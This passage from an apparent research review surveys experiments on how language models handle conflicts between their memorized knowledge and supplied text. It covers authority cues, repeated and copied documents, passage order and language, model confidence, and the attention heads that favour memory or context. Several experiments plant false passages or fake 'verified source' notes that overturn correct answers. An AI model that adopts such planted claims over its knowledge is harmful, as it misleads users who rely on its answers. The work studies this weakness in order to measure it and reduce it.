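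*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) found larger effects with trivia questions and free-text answers. In seven of eight models, adding the note "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", where X was wrong, overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. Gemini-3.1-Pro was the exception. GPT-5.4 was among the seven, although it had switched only 17% of the time for Ravikiran and Vohra's expert. The studies differ in their questions, wording and answer format, so results from one may be a poor guide to the other.

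Kumar and Chopra also varied the strength of the wording on the same questions. All five open models changed their answers least often after a hedged suggestion and most often after a verified source. Most of the eight models followed the verified source more often than they followed a user who claimed to be a domain expert and gave the same wrong answer.

### Are models weighing evidence?

Calling a model "persuaded" suggests that it has weighed the evidence. If it has, stronger evidence for a claim should shift its answer more, and wording that adds no evidence should not shift it at all. A model that responds to surface features will instead change its answer when the wording changes, even if the evidence stays the same.

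Authority cues are hard to classify because an expert's opinion is evidence. Ravikiran and Vohra don't treat every switch as irrational, because the models had not been told that the expert was invented. When the expert chose the right option, accuracy rose from about 49% with no cue to 84.9%. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a version of DeepSeek-R1 on medical exam questions: the higher the endorser's stated expertise, the more a correct endorsement helped and the more a wrong one hurt. Deferring to experts would be a good policy if such labels were reliable.

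The stated reliability figures are a better test, because changing them changes the strength of the evidence and leaves the rest of the sentence the same. If a question has ten options and a source's mistakes fall evenly on the nine wrong ones, a source that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of the option it chooses against any particular rival by 0.9 / (0.1/9), or 81. The factor is 9 at 50% reliability and 2.25 at 20%. A model that weighs evidence should therefore switch far more often for the 90% source.

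Gemma switched more often when the source was described as more accurate, going from 1.3% to 58.6%, and Claude showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Qwen switched about as often for a source that is usually wrong as for one that is usually right. This is strong evidence that it responds to the mention of an answer and ignores the stated accuracy. GPT-5.4's rate also changed little, but it was low throughout, so the model may have ignored the stated accuracy or its answers may have been hard to change. All four models switched more often for the expert than for the 90% source. The word "expert" could influence them beyond its value as evidence, though a model might also treat experts as more than 90% accurate.

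Other experiments add text that contains no evidence. The sentence that Wan and colleagues placed before a paragraph raised its win-rate without giving any reason to believe the paragraph, so those models from 2023 were responding at least partly to a surface feature. Schuster and colleagues could reverse a preference for a government source over a social media user by showing the user's table twice. Extra text does not always have such an effect. As a control, Kumar and Chopra added a factual note in the same format, and it overturned at most 2.9% of the open models' answers.

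Kumar and Chopra also considered whether a "verified" note works because it sounds confident and positive. In the four open models where they could reduce the note's influence by altering internal activity, removing the patterns associated with emotional tone did not reduce it. Tone therefore doesn't seem to be the cause, but a model could still have learned to follow the word "verified" without estimating how reliable the source is. Testing that would require changing the source's actual track record while keeping the word the same.

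## Does repeating a false claim across documents make models believe it?

A search tool usually returns several documents, which may disagree with each other as well as with the model. Liu and colleagues collected up to ten Google results for each of about 1,500 factual questions with a single correct answer. The pages gave conflicting answers for about a quarter of the questions. At least half of the pages supported the same answer in only 29% of those cases.

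A model could settle such a conflict by giving the answer that the most documents support, but this makes sense only if the documents reached that answer independently. Experiments on repetition vary four things that are easy to confuse: how many times the same sentence appears, how many differently worded texts make the same claim, how many independent sources agree, and where each text appears in the prompt. Position can affect the answer, and adding a copy of one text changes the positions of others.

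### Why only independent agreement is evidence

Suppose a source is right about yes-or-no questions 65% of the time, and nothing else favours either answer. If the source reports "yes", the probability of "yes" is 65%, or odds of 65 to 35. If three such sources make errors independently and all report "yes", the odds multiply and the probability rises to about 86%. But if two of them copied the first, they would have repeated its "yes" whether or not it was true, so the probability stays at 65%.

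Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the cases in between, where three reports share a source but each adds some errors of its own. If the correlation between one report being right and another being right is 0.3, three agreeing reports are worth 1.70 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.6 they are worth 1.27, and at 1 they are worth exactly one. For measurements whose errors follow a normal distribution, with correlation ρ between any two, an older formula gives the worth of k reports:

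Equivalent number of independent reports = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, ten reports are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of reports is ever worth more than two.

Copies are common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran a duplicate detector on 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet, usually because the outlets shared a news-agency story or an owner. The figure is a lower bound because the sample contained only about 28% of the collection, which left out many of the matching articles. In a test, the detector also missed every article that a language model had reworded, so simple text matching will not remove such copies.

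### Passages on both sides

In an extension of their composed-passage experiment, Xie and colleagues gave models up to four passages at once, some supporting the model's original answer and others the planted one. The extra passages were separate texts, either from Wikipedia or newly written by ChatGPT. The table gives the memorization ratio on PopQA for five of their eight models. The column headings show how many passages supported the original answer.

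| Model | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 30.0% | 43.0% | 63.3% | 86.2% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 75.4% | 91.0% | 99.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 2.6% | 34.6% | 58.4% | 65.1% | 83.7% | 91.7% |
| Llama2-70B | 3.0% | 21.6% | 58.4% | 62.9% | 72.9% | 96.0% |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6% | 49.5% | 51.7% | 75.7% | 87.7% | 99.1% |

The models tended to give the answer that most of the passages supported. GPT-4 kept its answer 8.9% of the time when both passages opposed it, but 91.0% of the time when two of three supported it. The models were also more likely to follow text that agreed with their memory. With one passage in support and two against, GPT-4 still kept its answer half the time. With the same split, Llama2-7B kept its answer 70.8% of the time on StrategyQA's reasoning questions.

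Xie and colleagues call this second effect confirmation bias, which may be too strong a term. Someone with good reason to believe an answer should keep it when the new evidence is evenly balanced, so a ratio above 50% in the "1 of 2" column is not necessarily a mistake. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much weight a model's initial probabilities retain after a message proposes an answer. Under Bayes' rule the weight would be 1. On arithmetic problems it was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models, so the models gave their initial probabilities too little weight. They accepted a wrong answer more readily if they had initially given it a high probability, but the difference was smaller than Bayes' rule requires.

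ChatGPT's ratio rose from 43.0% with "1 of 2" to 63.3% with "2 of 4". This increase is harder to explain, because the balance of passages is the same. The added passages came partly from a different source, so they may have been more convincing on one side than on the other.

### Order, rank and language

The order of the passages also affects which answer a model gives. When Xie and colleagues gave Llama2-7B one passage on each side, it kept its original answer 33.3% of the time if the supporting passage came first and 82.8% if the contrary passage came first, so it tended to follow the last passage. Google's PaLM2 showed the same pattern, while ChatGPT slightly favoured the first passage and GPT-4 hardly changed. On StrategyQA, Llama2-7B kept its original answer about 85% of the time in either order, so the effect depends on the task even for one model.

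A false statement doesn't always have more influence when it comes last before the question. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. They also added about 100 words of unrelated text on plant cells. One Pythia model favoured the false answer 92.5% of the time when this text came between the statement and the question, but only 40.7% of the time when the statement came directly before the question.

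A passage's rank in the search results can matter more than the number of passages. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, studied a T5 reader that was given 100 Wikipedia passages for each question. When they replaced the answer with another name in every passage, the memorization ratio on Natural Questions was 3.6%, compared with 27% for the single-passage reader of the 2021 study. They attribute the difference to better retrieval, since the correct answer appeared in the 100 passages for almost 90% of questions.

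On average, about 17 of the 100 passages mentioned the correct answer. When Chen and colleagues altered only a random half of these, the reader gave the original answer 52% of the time and the planted one 25% of the time. They conclude that the reader relied on its memory to settle the conflict. Leftover clues in the altered passages may also have pointed it to the original answer, since it favoured that answer less when the alternative was more realistic.

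Altering a random quarter of the answer-bearing passages changed about 8% of the replies, while altering the highest-ranked quarter changed about 30%. In another test, when only the three passages that the reader model's attention weighted most heavily kept the original answer, the model still gave that answer 69% of the time, although roughly 14 other passages contradicted it. The model's confidence was a poor indicator of conflict, since its probability for the correct answer fell in only about half of the Natural Questions cases, whether a quarter or all of the passages were altered.

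The language of a passage also affects how often it corrects a model's wrong answers. In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) translated questions and passages from Xie and colleagues' datasets into ten languages and tested six models. Passages in Chinese, Japanese and Bengali corrected wrong answers more often on reasoning questions than on questions about names. Passages in Icelandic and Swahili, which have less training text but use the Latin alphabet, did comparatively well on names. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the amount of training data matters most for reasoning, while similarity of language and script matters most for facts about entities. Spelling could explain part of the result on names, since a model that reads a name in Japanese script has to convert it before answering in English.

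They also gave models a true passage in one language and a false one in another. Models were much more accurate when the question was in the language of the true passage. When GPT-4o-mini already knew the PopQA answer in both languages, it was right 66.0% of the time if the question was in the language of the true passage and 29.1% if it was in the language of the false one. (The paper describes the categories behind these figures in two incompatible ways, and only this reading fits a test with one true and one false passage.) Two users could therefore give a model the same documents and get different answers because they asked in different languages.

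### Repeating the same text

Fouilhé and colleagues tested repetition by stating the false capital one, two, four or eight times in a row. With two copies, Pythia models of every size favoured the false answer 85% to 97% of the time, and further copies added little. In a related test that scored answers differently, a single copy made the 2.8-billion-parameter model favour the false answer only 29% of the time.

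This result is weak evidence about belief. The Pythia models are text predictors without post-training, and the paragraph about plant cells raised the share of false answers in that model about as much as a second copy of the statement did. The researchers did not repeat the statement for the other model families, in which the plant cell paragraph often lowered that share.

Schuster and colleagues tested what it takes to overturn their models' preference for a government agency over a social media user. They added support for the user's version in three ways:

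- Two identical tables from two different users shifted the models' probabilities by an average of 33.9 percentage points.
- Two identical tables from the same user shifted them by 30.0 points.
- One table that named both users shifted them by only 6.2 points.

Both kinds of double table led all 13 models to prefer the social media version, while the single table with two names did not reverse the preference for the government. So the models were responding mainly to repeated text, not to the number of sources. An instruction to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. Fine-tuning one small model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect by 78%.

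How software divides a text can have a similar effect. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small open models the same 160 words either as one search record or as four. Splitting one source's text into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four sources into one record lowered the probability of the answer they supported by 9 to 32 points.

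### Copies compared with different reports

Metales and colleagues directly compared exact copies of a report with differently worded reports. They asked four models to judge 80 false claims about invented people as true or false. Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. The table shows the share they accepted when the prompt included invented news reports.

| Model | One report | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets | Three wordings, three outlets | Three copies, labelled as one source |
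|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 0% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 62% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 61% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Llama and phi4 accepted far more claims when three outlets carried identical text, and adding a note that the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference. Gemini Flash accepted most claims after a single report, so copies could add little. Llama accepted claims less often when the three reports were worded differently than when they were identical, and only Gemini Pro accepted them significantly more often. Different wording does not make reports independent, because anyone can reword one story three times.

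Gemini Pro also failed to count the sources correctly when given the note. It accepted none of the claims, when it should have accepted about 64% if it had treated the three copies as one report. It also rejected true claims about invented people, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning. More copies did not always increase acceptance either. With ten copies, phi4's acceptance fell from 90% to 50% and Llama's from 71% to 44%.

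Because the people were invented, the models knew nothing that contradicted the reports. Metales and colleagues also tested false claims that contradict well-known facts. Gemini Pro accepted 6% of these claims with no report, 16% with three copies of the same report and 31% with three differently worded reports. For Gemini Flash, the figures were 6%, 31% and 51%. Knowing the facts therefore protected the models considerably, though less against reworded reports. The published results for these claims don't include a single-report condition, so they don't show how much of the increase came from repetition and how much from seeing any report at all. Acceptance of genuine updates to known facts rose similarly.

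Telling a model to count each source once can make its answers worse, as Shao and colleagues found with newer models. They gave each model six reports from two sources and stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly they depended on each other. When reports from the same source were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without the instruction. When given the instruction, they followed it in all 744 cases, and their probabilities moved further from the correct ones. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the same instruction made answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were exact copies. Documents from a web search rarely come with figures for reliability and dependence, so a model would first have to work out which of them are copies.

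## Does a model hold on to facts it knows well?

A false document should be less likely to change a model's answer when the model met the fact thousands of times in training than when it is only guessing. Experiments mostly find this effect, but it is often weak, and some models don't show it. Researchers also measure how well a model knows a fact in several ways, which can give conflicting results.

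### Graded errors

Wu and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, dates, names and places. GPT-4o wrote the questions from real pages, including a medical reference site, Associated Press stories and Wikipedia articles. The researchers report 1,294 questions, although the six sets they list add up to 1,278.

The models received the passage that answers each question, both in its original form and with the answer changed by a controlled amount. Doses, records and news figures were multiplied by ten factors from 0.1 to 10, and years were moved by up to a century in 20-year steps. Names and places were changed at three levels, so "Bob Green" became "Rob Greene" (slight), "Bilgorn Grevalle" (significant) or "Blob Lawnface" (comical).

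The table covers cases where either the model's closed-book answer or the document was right, but not both. The first three columns of figures are for cases where the closed-book answer was right, and the last two are for cases where the document was right.

| Model | Kept its correct answer | Followed the false document | Gave another answer | Followed the true document | Kept its wrong answer |
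|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% | 4.1% |

The models differed mainly in how they handled false documents. GPT-4o and Claude Opus followed true documents equally often, but GPT-4o adopted false answers about twice as often. Only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 overrode their own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time, although the paper's abstract gives that figure for models in general.

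The paper also gives Claude Opus a context bias of 15.7%, which looks inconsistent with the table. This is half of 31.3%, and the other models' figures are also halved, apparently because Wu and colleagues calculated them as a share of all conflicts, including those in which the document was right. Their own definition counts every wrong answer given after a false document, so Opus's context bias should be 41.5% (31.3% + 10.2%) and GPT-4o's should be 67.3%.

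Some newer models do worse on a similar test. Pham Van and Tran took questions that a Qwen model and a Llama model had answered correctly unaided, and added false documents. The models were allowed to use their own knowledge, but Qwen gave the right answer only 8.2% of the time and Llama 12.0%.

### The size of the error and the model's confidence

The averages in the table combine subtle errors with absurd ones, but models adopted an altered value less often the further it was from their own answer. For numbers, Wu and colleagues measured this distance on a logarithmic scale, so doubling a dose and halving it count as equally large errors. At the same distance, Claude Opus followed false documents about 30% less often than GPT-4o.

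Rejecting a large error takes less knowledge than rejecting a small one. A model with only a rough idea of a drug's usual dose can reject a figure that is ten times too high, but has no basis for rejecting one that is 20% too high. A model that rejects absurd errors may therefore not know the exact fact.

The researchers also compared how often each model followed the document with how confident it was in its closed-book answer, the one it gave without the document. They measured confidence by the average probability the model gave to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in that answer. Only GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 made these probabilities available. In all six subject areas, the models followed the document less often when they were more confident in their closed-book answers. The slopes of the fitted lines ranged from −0.1 to −0.45.

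A slope of −0.45 means the rate of following the document falls by 4.5 percentage points for every 10-point rise in confidence. Suppose a model follows the document 80% of the time when its confidence is 30%. At 90% confidence, the predicted rate is 80 − 0.45 × 60, or 53%. With a slope of −0.1, it would be 74%. In this example, a very confident model follows the document more than half the time even with the steepest slope.

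In his first study, Jeripity Venkata found that simply having the right answer made little difference to most of the newer models. When the reminder and the false sentence were in one message, Llama 4 Maverick adopted the false answer 83.0% of the time if its own answer had been wrong and 56.6% of the time if its own answer had been right. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, the gap was under 5 points and not statistically significant. Most of these models accepted nearly every false sentence in this condition, so a difference had little room to appear.

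### Larger models and missing knowledge

If confidence and familiarity protect an answer, larger models should keep more of their answers, because they learn more facts. In a reproduction of a 2023 study by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, Fouilhé and colleagues tested this on 31 open models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. As in their test of repetition, they followed a false statement with a question about the same fact. Their main set had 47,299 prompts about the capitals of 218 countries. Five smaller sets covered athletes' sports, books' authors, companies' headquarters and founders, and official languages.

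Larger models tended to give the memorized answer more often. Across all six kinds of fact, the rank correlation between a model's size and its rate of memorized answers was 0.53, where 1 would mean that every larger model had a higher rate than every smaller one. The correlation was strong among the Qwen3 base models, which have had no post-training, but among the Pythia models, larger models tended to give the memorized answer less often for company headquarters.

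Part of this effect comes from missing knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues also asked for each fact without supplying a false statement, and found that GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the set. So when these models repeated the false author, they were not abandoning a memorized answer.

The results for different kinds of fact fit this explanation. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters could recall most capitals and official languages unaided, so a document that contradicted those facts usually did conflict with what the model knew. The correlations with size were 0.48 and 0.43 for those two sets, and between 0.77 and 0.81 for the other four, where small models often knew nothing. Knowing more facts therefore probably accounts for a good part of large models' apparent resistance to contradicting documents, although Fouilhé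 and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with only the facts each model knew.

Very small models may also follow a statement without using its meaning. When the researchers added "not" to the statement, as in "The capital of Poland is *not* London", the smallest Pythia model still favoured the named city 97% of the time, compared with 96% without the "not". For the largest Pythia model, the share fell from 51% to 9%. The smallest model was apparently just repeating a city from the prompt.

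### Different measures of knowing a fact

Experimenters cannot observe directly how firmly a model has stored a fact, so they use substitutes. One is *frequency*, or how often the fact or its subject appears in the training text. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* measures this unusually directly, because the training data of the Pythia models are public. It defines a *susceptibility score* for each question, which is the average of the persuasion scores of many contexts:

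χ(q) = Σ p(c) × ψ(c, q)

Here ψ(c, q) is the persuasion score of context c for question q, p(c) is the probability of that context, and the sum runs over all contexts.

For one Pythia model, susceptibility scores were significantly lower for questions about real people, places and works than for questions about invented ones in 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open questions, and in 61 with yes-or-no questions. The researchers also counted how often each subject appeared within 50 words of its answer in the training text. The correlation between this count and susceptibility was only −0.23. The model's answers about common facts were rarely easy to sway, but its answers about rare ones ranged from very easy to quite hard to sway.

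Most developers do not publish their training data, so Fouilhé and colleagues estimated how often each country appears in it from how common the country's name is in ordinary web, news and encyclopedia text. In 17 of the 31 models, memorized answers were clearly more frequent for countries with more common names. The largest Pythia model gave the memorized capital 10.9% of the time for the tenth of countries with the rarest names and 74.5% of the time for the tenth with the most common. For Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study, the figures were 11.4% and 9.3%.

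Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations for such exceptions. The Qwen3 models trained on about 120 times as much text as Pythia, so they may have learned even rare capitals well, or the word counts may poorly reflect their training data. There is a simpler possible explanation for Qwen3-14B. It almost never gave the memorized capital in this test, whatever the country, so frequency could make little difference.

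*Popularity*, usually counted in Wikipedia page views, is another common substitute for how well a model knows a fact. It describes the subject rather than the particular fact, so a model may have read a great deal about a famous composer without learning who taught her the violin. In Jeripity Venkata's earlier experiment, popularity did predict resistance once models had committed to an answer, but Augenstein reports that a fact's changeability was a better predictor of persuasion.

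In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models statements contradicting the facts about 100 very popular subjects and 100 obscure ones, and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Among the obscure subjects, popularity, measured by page views, predicted neither the rating nor the final answer. The ratings did predict the answer, averaging 2.98 when models adopted the false answer and 4.42 when they kept the correct one. Ratings were also slightly higher when the model had known the fact unaided, but this accounted for only about 2% of the variation. The models gave the rating after writing out their reasoning about the conflict, so it may partly reflect a decision they had already reached.

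*Token probability*, which ClashEval uses to measure confidence, can be high for a wrong answer. Llama-3 had the highest average confidence of the three models, at 73%, and the lowest closed-book accuracy, at 23%. GPT-4o was about equally confident about sports records (50%) and news (47%), but it answered 63% of the sports questions correctly and 9% of the news questions. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) describes a Mistral model that gave 1851 instead of 1949 as the founding year of the University of San Diego, with a confidence of 0.976. A high probability shows that the model gave every other answer a much lower probability. This can happen whether the model has learned the fact or has learned nothing relevant and produces a plausible answer.

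Researchers can also check how stable an answer is by asking the same question many times. A related measure, semantic entropy, is how widely the replies are spread after they are grouped by meaning. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they then showed the model made-up replies attributed to other AI agents, all giving the same plausible wrong answer, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

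Stability, like token probability, is measured when no rival answer is present. A document supplies one, so the result need not carry over. Xu and colleagues therefore proposed testing what else the model knows about the correct answer. If the answer is a mathematician, for instance, they might ask about the person's profession, nationality and career. They combine the results in a score:

S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

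Here p is the share of attempts in which the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for m related questions. If a model always gets the main question right but gets two related ones right 90% and 40% of the time, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6.

The researchers compared the top and bottom 35% of facts by this score, using only facts that the model had answered correctly every time. When they attributed misleading text to sources such as blogs or academic papers, the Qwen3 model's accuracy fell by 14.6% for facts with high scores and by 24.3% for those with low scores. The three other models showed gaps in the same direction. But facts with high scores were also more popular and easier, so related knowledge may not explain the smaller drop. Across versions of Qwen2.5 from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the gap did not shrink or grow consistently with size.

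The fall to 33.8% may also be an extreme case. In the main experiment, which used more carefully checked questions, the model's accuracy after unanimous wrong replies from other agents was 62% for facts with low scores and 81% for facts with high scores.

### Is reliance on memory a fixed property of a model?

Fouilhé and colleagues tested whether each model has a fixed tendency to rely on its memory. If it did, small changes to the prompt would not matter much. They kept the false statement the same and changed how they asked for the capital, using a plain question and four unfinished sentences, including "The capital of Poland is" and "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

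Qwen3-14B favoured the memorized capital 0% of the time after the plain question and 95% of the time after "Of course". Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to 95.2%. The differences were much smaller in the old GPT-2 models, at 7 to 16 points. The paper's abstract gives the largest effect of wording as 80 points, which matches an earlier test on the Pythia models alone, while the 95-point difference comes from the test on all 31 models. The researchers do not explain why "Of course" has this effect. Writers often use the phrase to introduce something everyone knows, so a model may have learned to continue it with common knowledge.

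The same 31 models also all gave the false answer more often when a fluent passage of about 120 tokens supported the false claim than when a single sentence did. The increase ranged from 1 to 57 percentage points. Qwen3-8B without post-training went from 39% to 97%.

These experiments probably overstate how much wording matters in ordinary use. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model raw text to continue, including those trained as chat assistants, and limited replies to about ten tokens. People don't normally use assistants this way, and the limit leaves a reasoning model no room to reason.

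Wu and colleagues found smaller shifts of the same kind in commercial assistants under more realistic conditions. When they added four related documents to the altered one, GPT-4o followed the false answer 38.3% of the time, down from 58.2%. Claude Opus changed less, from 28.7% to 23.7%, but it became worse at using true documents, following them 77.8% of the time, down from 90.1%. In a separate test, GPT-4 followed the document less often when invited to use its judgement than when instructed to take the text literally, and its confidence had more effect on whether it followed the document.

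How much a model relies on memory therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. When given the same documents and the same prompt, GPT-4o and Claude Opus differed by about 30 points with one document and about 15 with five. A ranking of models by their reliance on memory thus holds only for the kind of prompt used to produce it.

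## What happens inside the network when document and memory disagree?

The experiments described so far compare the text a model receives with the answer it gives. With access to a model's weights, researchers can also examine the calculations in between and alter them to see whether the answer changes. Most of this work uses open models that are small by current standards.

These models are transformers, networks that process text in a series of layers. For each token (a word or part of a word), the network keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*, and each layer adds its output to these numbers. Part of that output comes from the layer's *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The rest comes from a *feed-forward layer*, which processes each token's numbers separately and stores many of the facts the model has learned. After the last layer,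 the network converts the final token's numbers into a score for every possible next token.

Because each part adds its output to the stream, researchers can apply that final conversion to one head's contribution alone and see how much the head raises or lowers a particular answer's score. This method can be unreliable, especially in the early layers.

### One prompt through the layers

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, built 62,992 prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" A model can recall "Warsaw" from its weights or copy "London" from the prompt. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, ran prompts of almost the same form through GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers, while switching off parts of the network to measure how the probability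 of the answer changed.

The early feed-forward layers seem to add related information to each word, since switching them off had a large effect, while switching off the late ones had almost none. Attention heads then carry the question to the last word of the prompt, where the model will produce its answer. The requested property (the capital) arrives before the country (Poland).

Both candidate answers reach the last word in the middle and late layers. When the model gave the memorized answer, blocking the path from "London" made that answer more likely, while blocking the path from "Poland" in the false sentence made it less likely. The false sentence therefore supplies a rival answer but also helps the model recall the true one by naming the country. This may partly explain why passages with swapped names so often fail to change a model's answer.

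*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes one attention head that performs the recall step by converting the country's name to the name of its capital city while moving it to the last word. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the scores of the two answers separate clearly only in the second half of the network, in every model family they tested.

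When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL one sentence naming a country's true capital and another naming a false one, it answered with the true capital 97.6% of the time. It copied the answer from the sentence that agreed with its memory and no longer recalled it from the country's name.

### Heads that favour one answer

Yu and colleagues looked for individual attention heads that control which capital the model gives. Pythia-1.4b has 384 heads, and for each one they measured how much it raised the score of the memorized capital relative to the one in the prompt. They then took a head in layer 15 that favoured memorized answers and multiplied its output by −0.7, which weakens and reverses its contribution. The share of replies giving the capital in the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share giving the memorized capital fell from 43% to 4%.

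Pushing the model the other way was harder, as strengthening the same head raised the share of memorized answers only from 43% to 50%. The head's weights mostly promote words connected with geography, and when the researchers applied the same change to many other kinds of facts, both memorized and copied answers became less common. Yu and colleagues conclude that the head encodes information about places rather than a more abstract notion of truth.

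A memorized answer can also win because the network suppresses the document's answer. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small completed 96% of them with the false word. Two of its 144 attention heads accounted for about 70% of the total push away from the false word. Both heads drew mainly on "Google" and lowered its score, although the researchers had expected such heads to draw on "iPhone" and promote "Apple".

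Ortu and colleagues then multiplied these two heads' attention to the false word by five. True answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, a similar change to three heads raised them from 30% to 50%.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms*", repeated the study. They confirmed most of its findings on the same two models but found several reasons for caution:

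- GPT-2 small's top prediction was the true word for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts when the false statement was absent, so many of the original "conflicts" may not have been conflicts. The reproduction excluded these.
- More than half of the prompts were about vehicles or electronics, and many product names contained the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". Strengthening the two heads made true answers more common than false ones for these topics and for internet and telecoms, but for no others.
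- Rewording the unfinished sentence as a question raised GPT-2 small's true answers from 5% to about 50%, roughly as much as changing the heads did.
- In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, the researchers found only one head that strongly favoured the false word. Disabling it, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true one, raised true answers only from 15% to 22%.

The last result could mean that newer models spread the work over more heads, or that the method fails to find the important ones.

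Jin and colleagues proposed a more general division between *memory heads*, which retrieve learned facts, and *context heads*, which retrieve answers from the prompt. To find context heads, they ran the model twice, once on the normal prompt and once with the false answer replaced by a marker for an unknown word. Then they inserted one head's output from the altered run into the normal run and measured how the balance between the learned answer and the false one changed.

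On average across eight models, removing context heads raised memorized answers about capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised answers from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. Heads identified on capitals also influenced answers about other facts, but often less. In GPT-2 XL, removing context heads raised memorized answers from 59.2% to 97.9% for capitals, but only from 37.2% to 50.9% in a test on countries.

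### Heads that do both

Dividing heads into memory heads and context heads works only if each head keeps its role when the passage changes. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this with a single false sentence and with a coherent false passage. In Gemma-2b, a small model, they picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the document's answer after the single sentence. Two of those heads had the opposite effect when removed after the coherent passage. Removing one of these two raised the probability by 0.13 after the single sentence but lowered it by 0.17 after the passage.

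Changes to several heads also interfered with each other. With a coherent passage, the memorized answer had a probability of 0.03. The best single change raised it to 0.12 and the best three together raised it to 0.24, but the best ten together raised it only to 0.14. Changing an early head alters what later heads receive, so a later head may no longer do what it did when tested alone.

Li and colleagues call this mixture of roles the *superposition of contextual information and parametric memory*. They show how it can arise in a simplified two-layer network that learns both to recall facts and to copy a word that followed an earlier cue. One head can learn to do both. When a prompt triggers both at once, the network gives the recalled answer if

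e^(C₁) × C₃ < e^(C₂) × C₄

Here C₁ is how strongly the head attends to the word it could copy, and C₂ is how strongly it attends to the subject of the stored fact. C₃ and C₄ are how strongly it then promotes the copied answer and the recalled answer, respectively. If C₃ and C₄ are equal and C₁ is 1 more than C₂, copying is about 2.7 times as strong as recall. All four numbers come from training, and none represents whether the document is true.

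Li and colleagues developed JuICE ("Just Run Twice") to steer a model despite these mixed roles. It has two stages and does not retrain the model.

1. **Choosing the heads.** The researchers scale each head's output up or down on a small set of examples, four in the main experiments, and measure the effect on the desired answer. They discard any head that makes this answer less likely in any type of conflict, and keep the few with the largest total effect, for instance five.
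2. **Running the model twice.** The first run is normal, and the software saves the outputs of the chosen heads. In the second run, it adds scaled copies of those saved outputs to the same heads. The corrections therefore come from a run that no other change has disturbed.

The table shows average accuracy on six kinds of fact, such as capitals, book authors and company founders, when the aim was to keep the memorized answer. PH3 is Jin and colleagues' method of removing heads.

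| Model | Method | No false text | One false sentence | Coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | None | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2b | PH3 | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Gemma-2b | JuICE with one run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2b | JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama2-7B | None | 82.5% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
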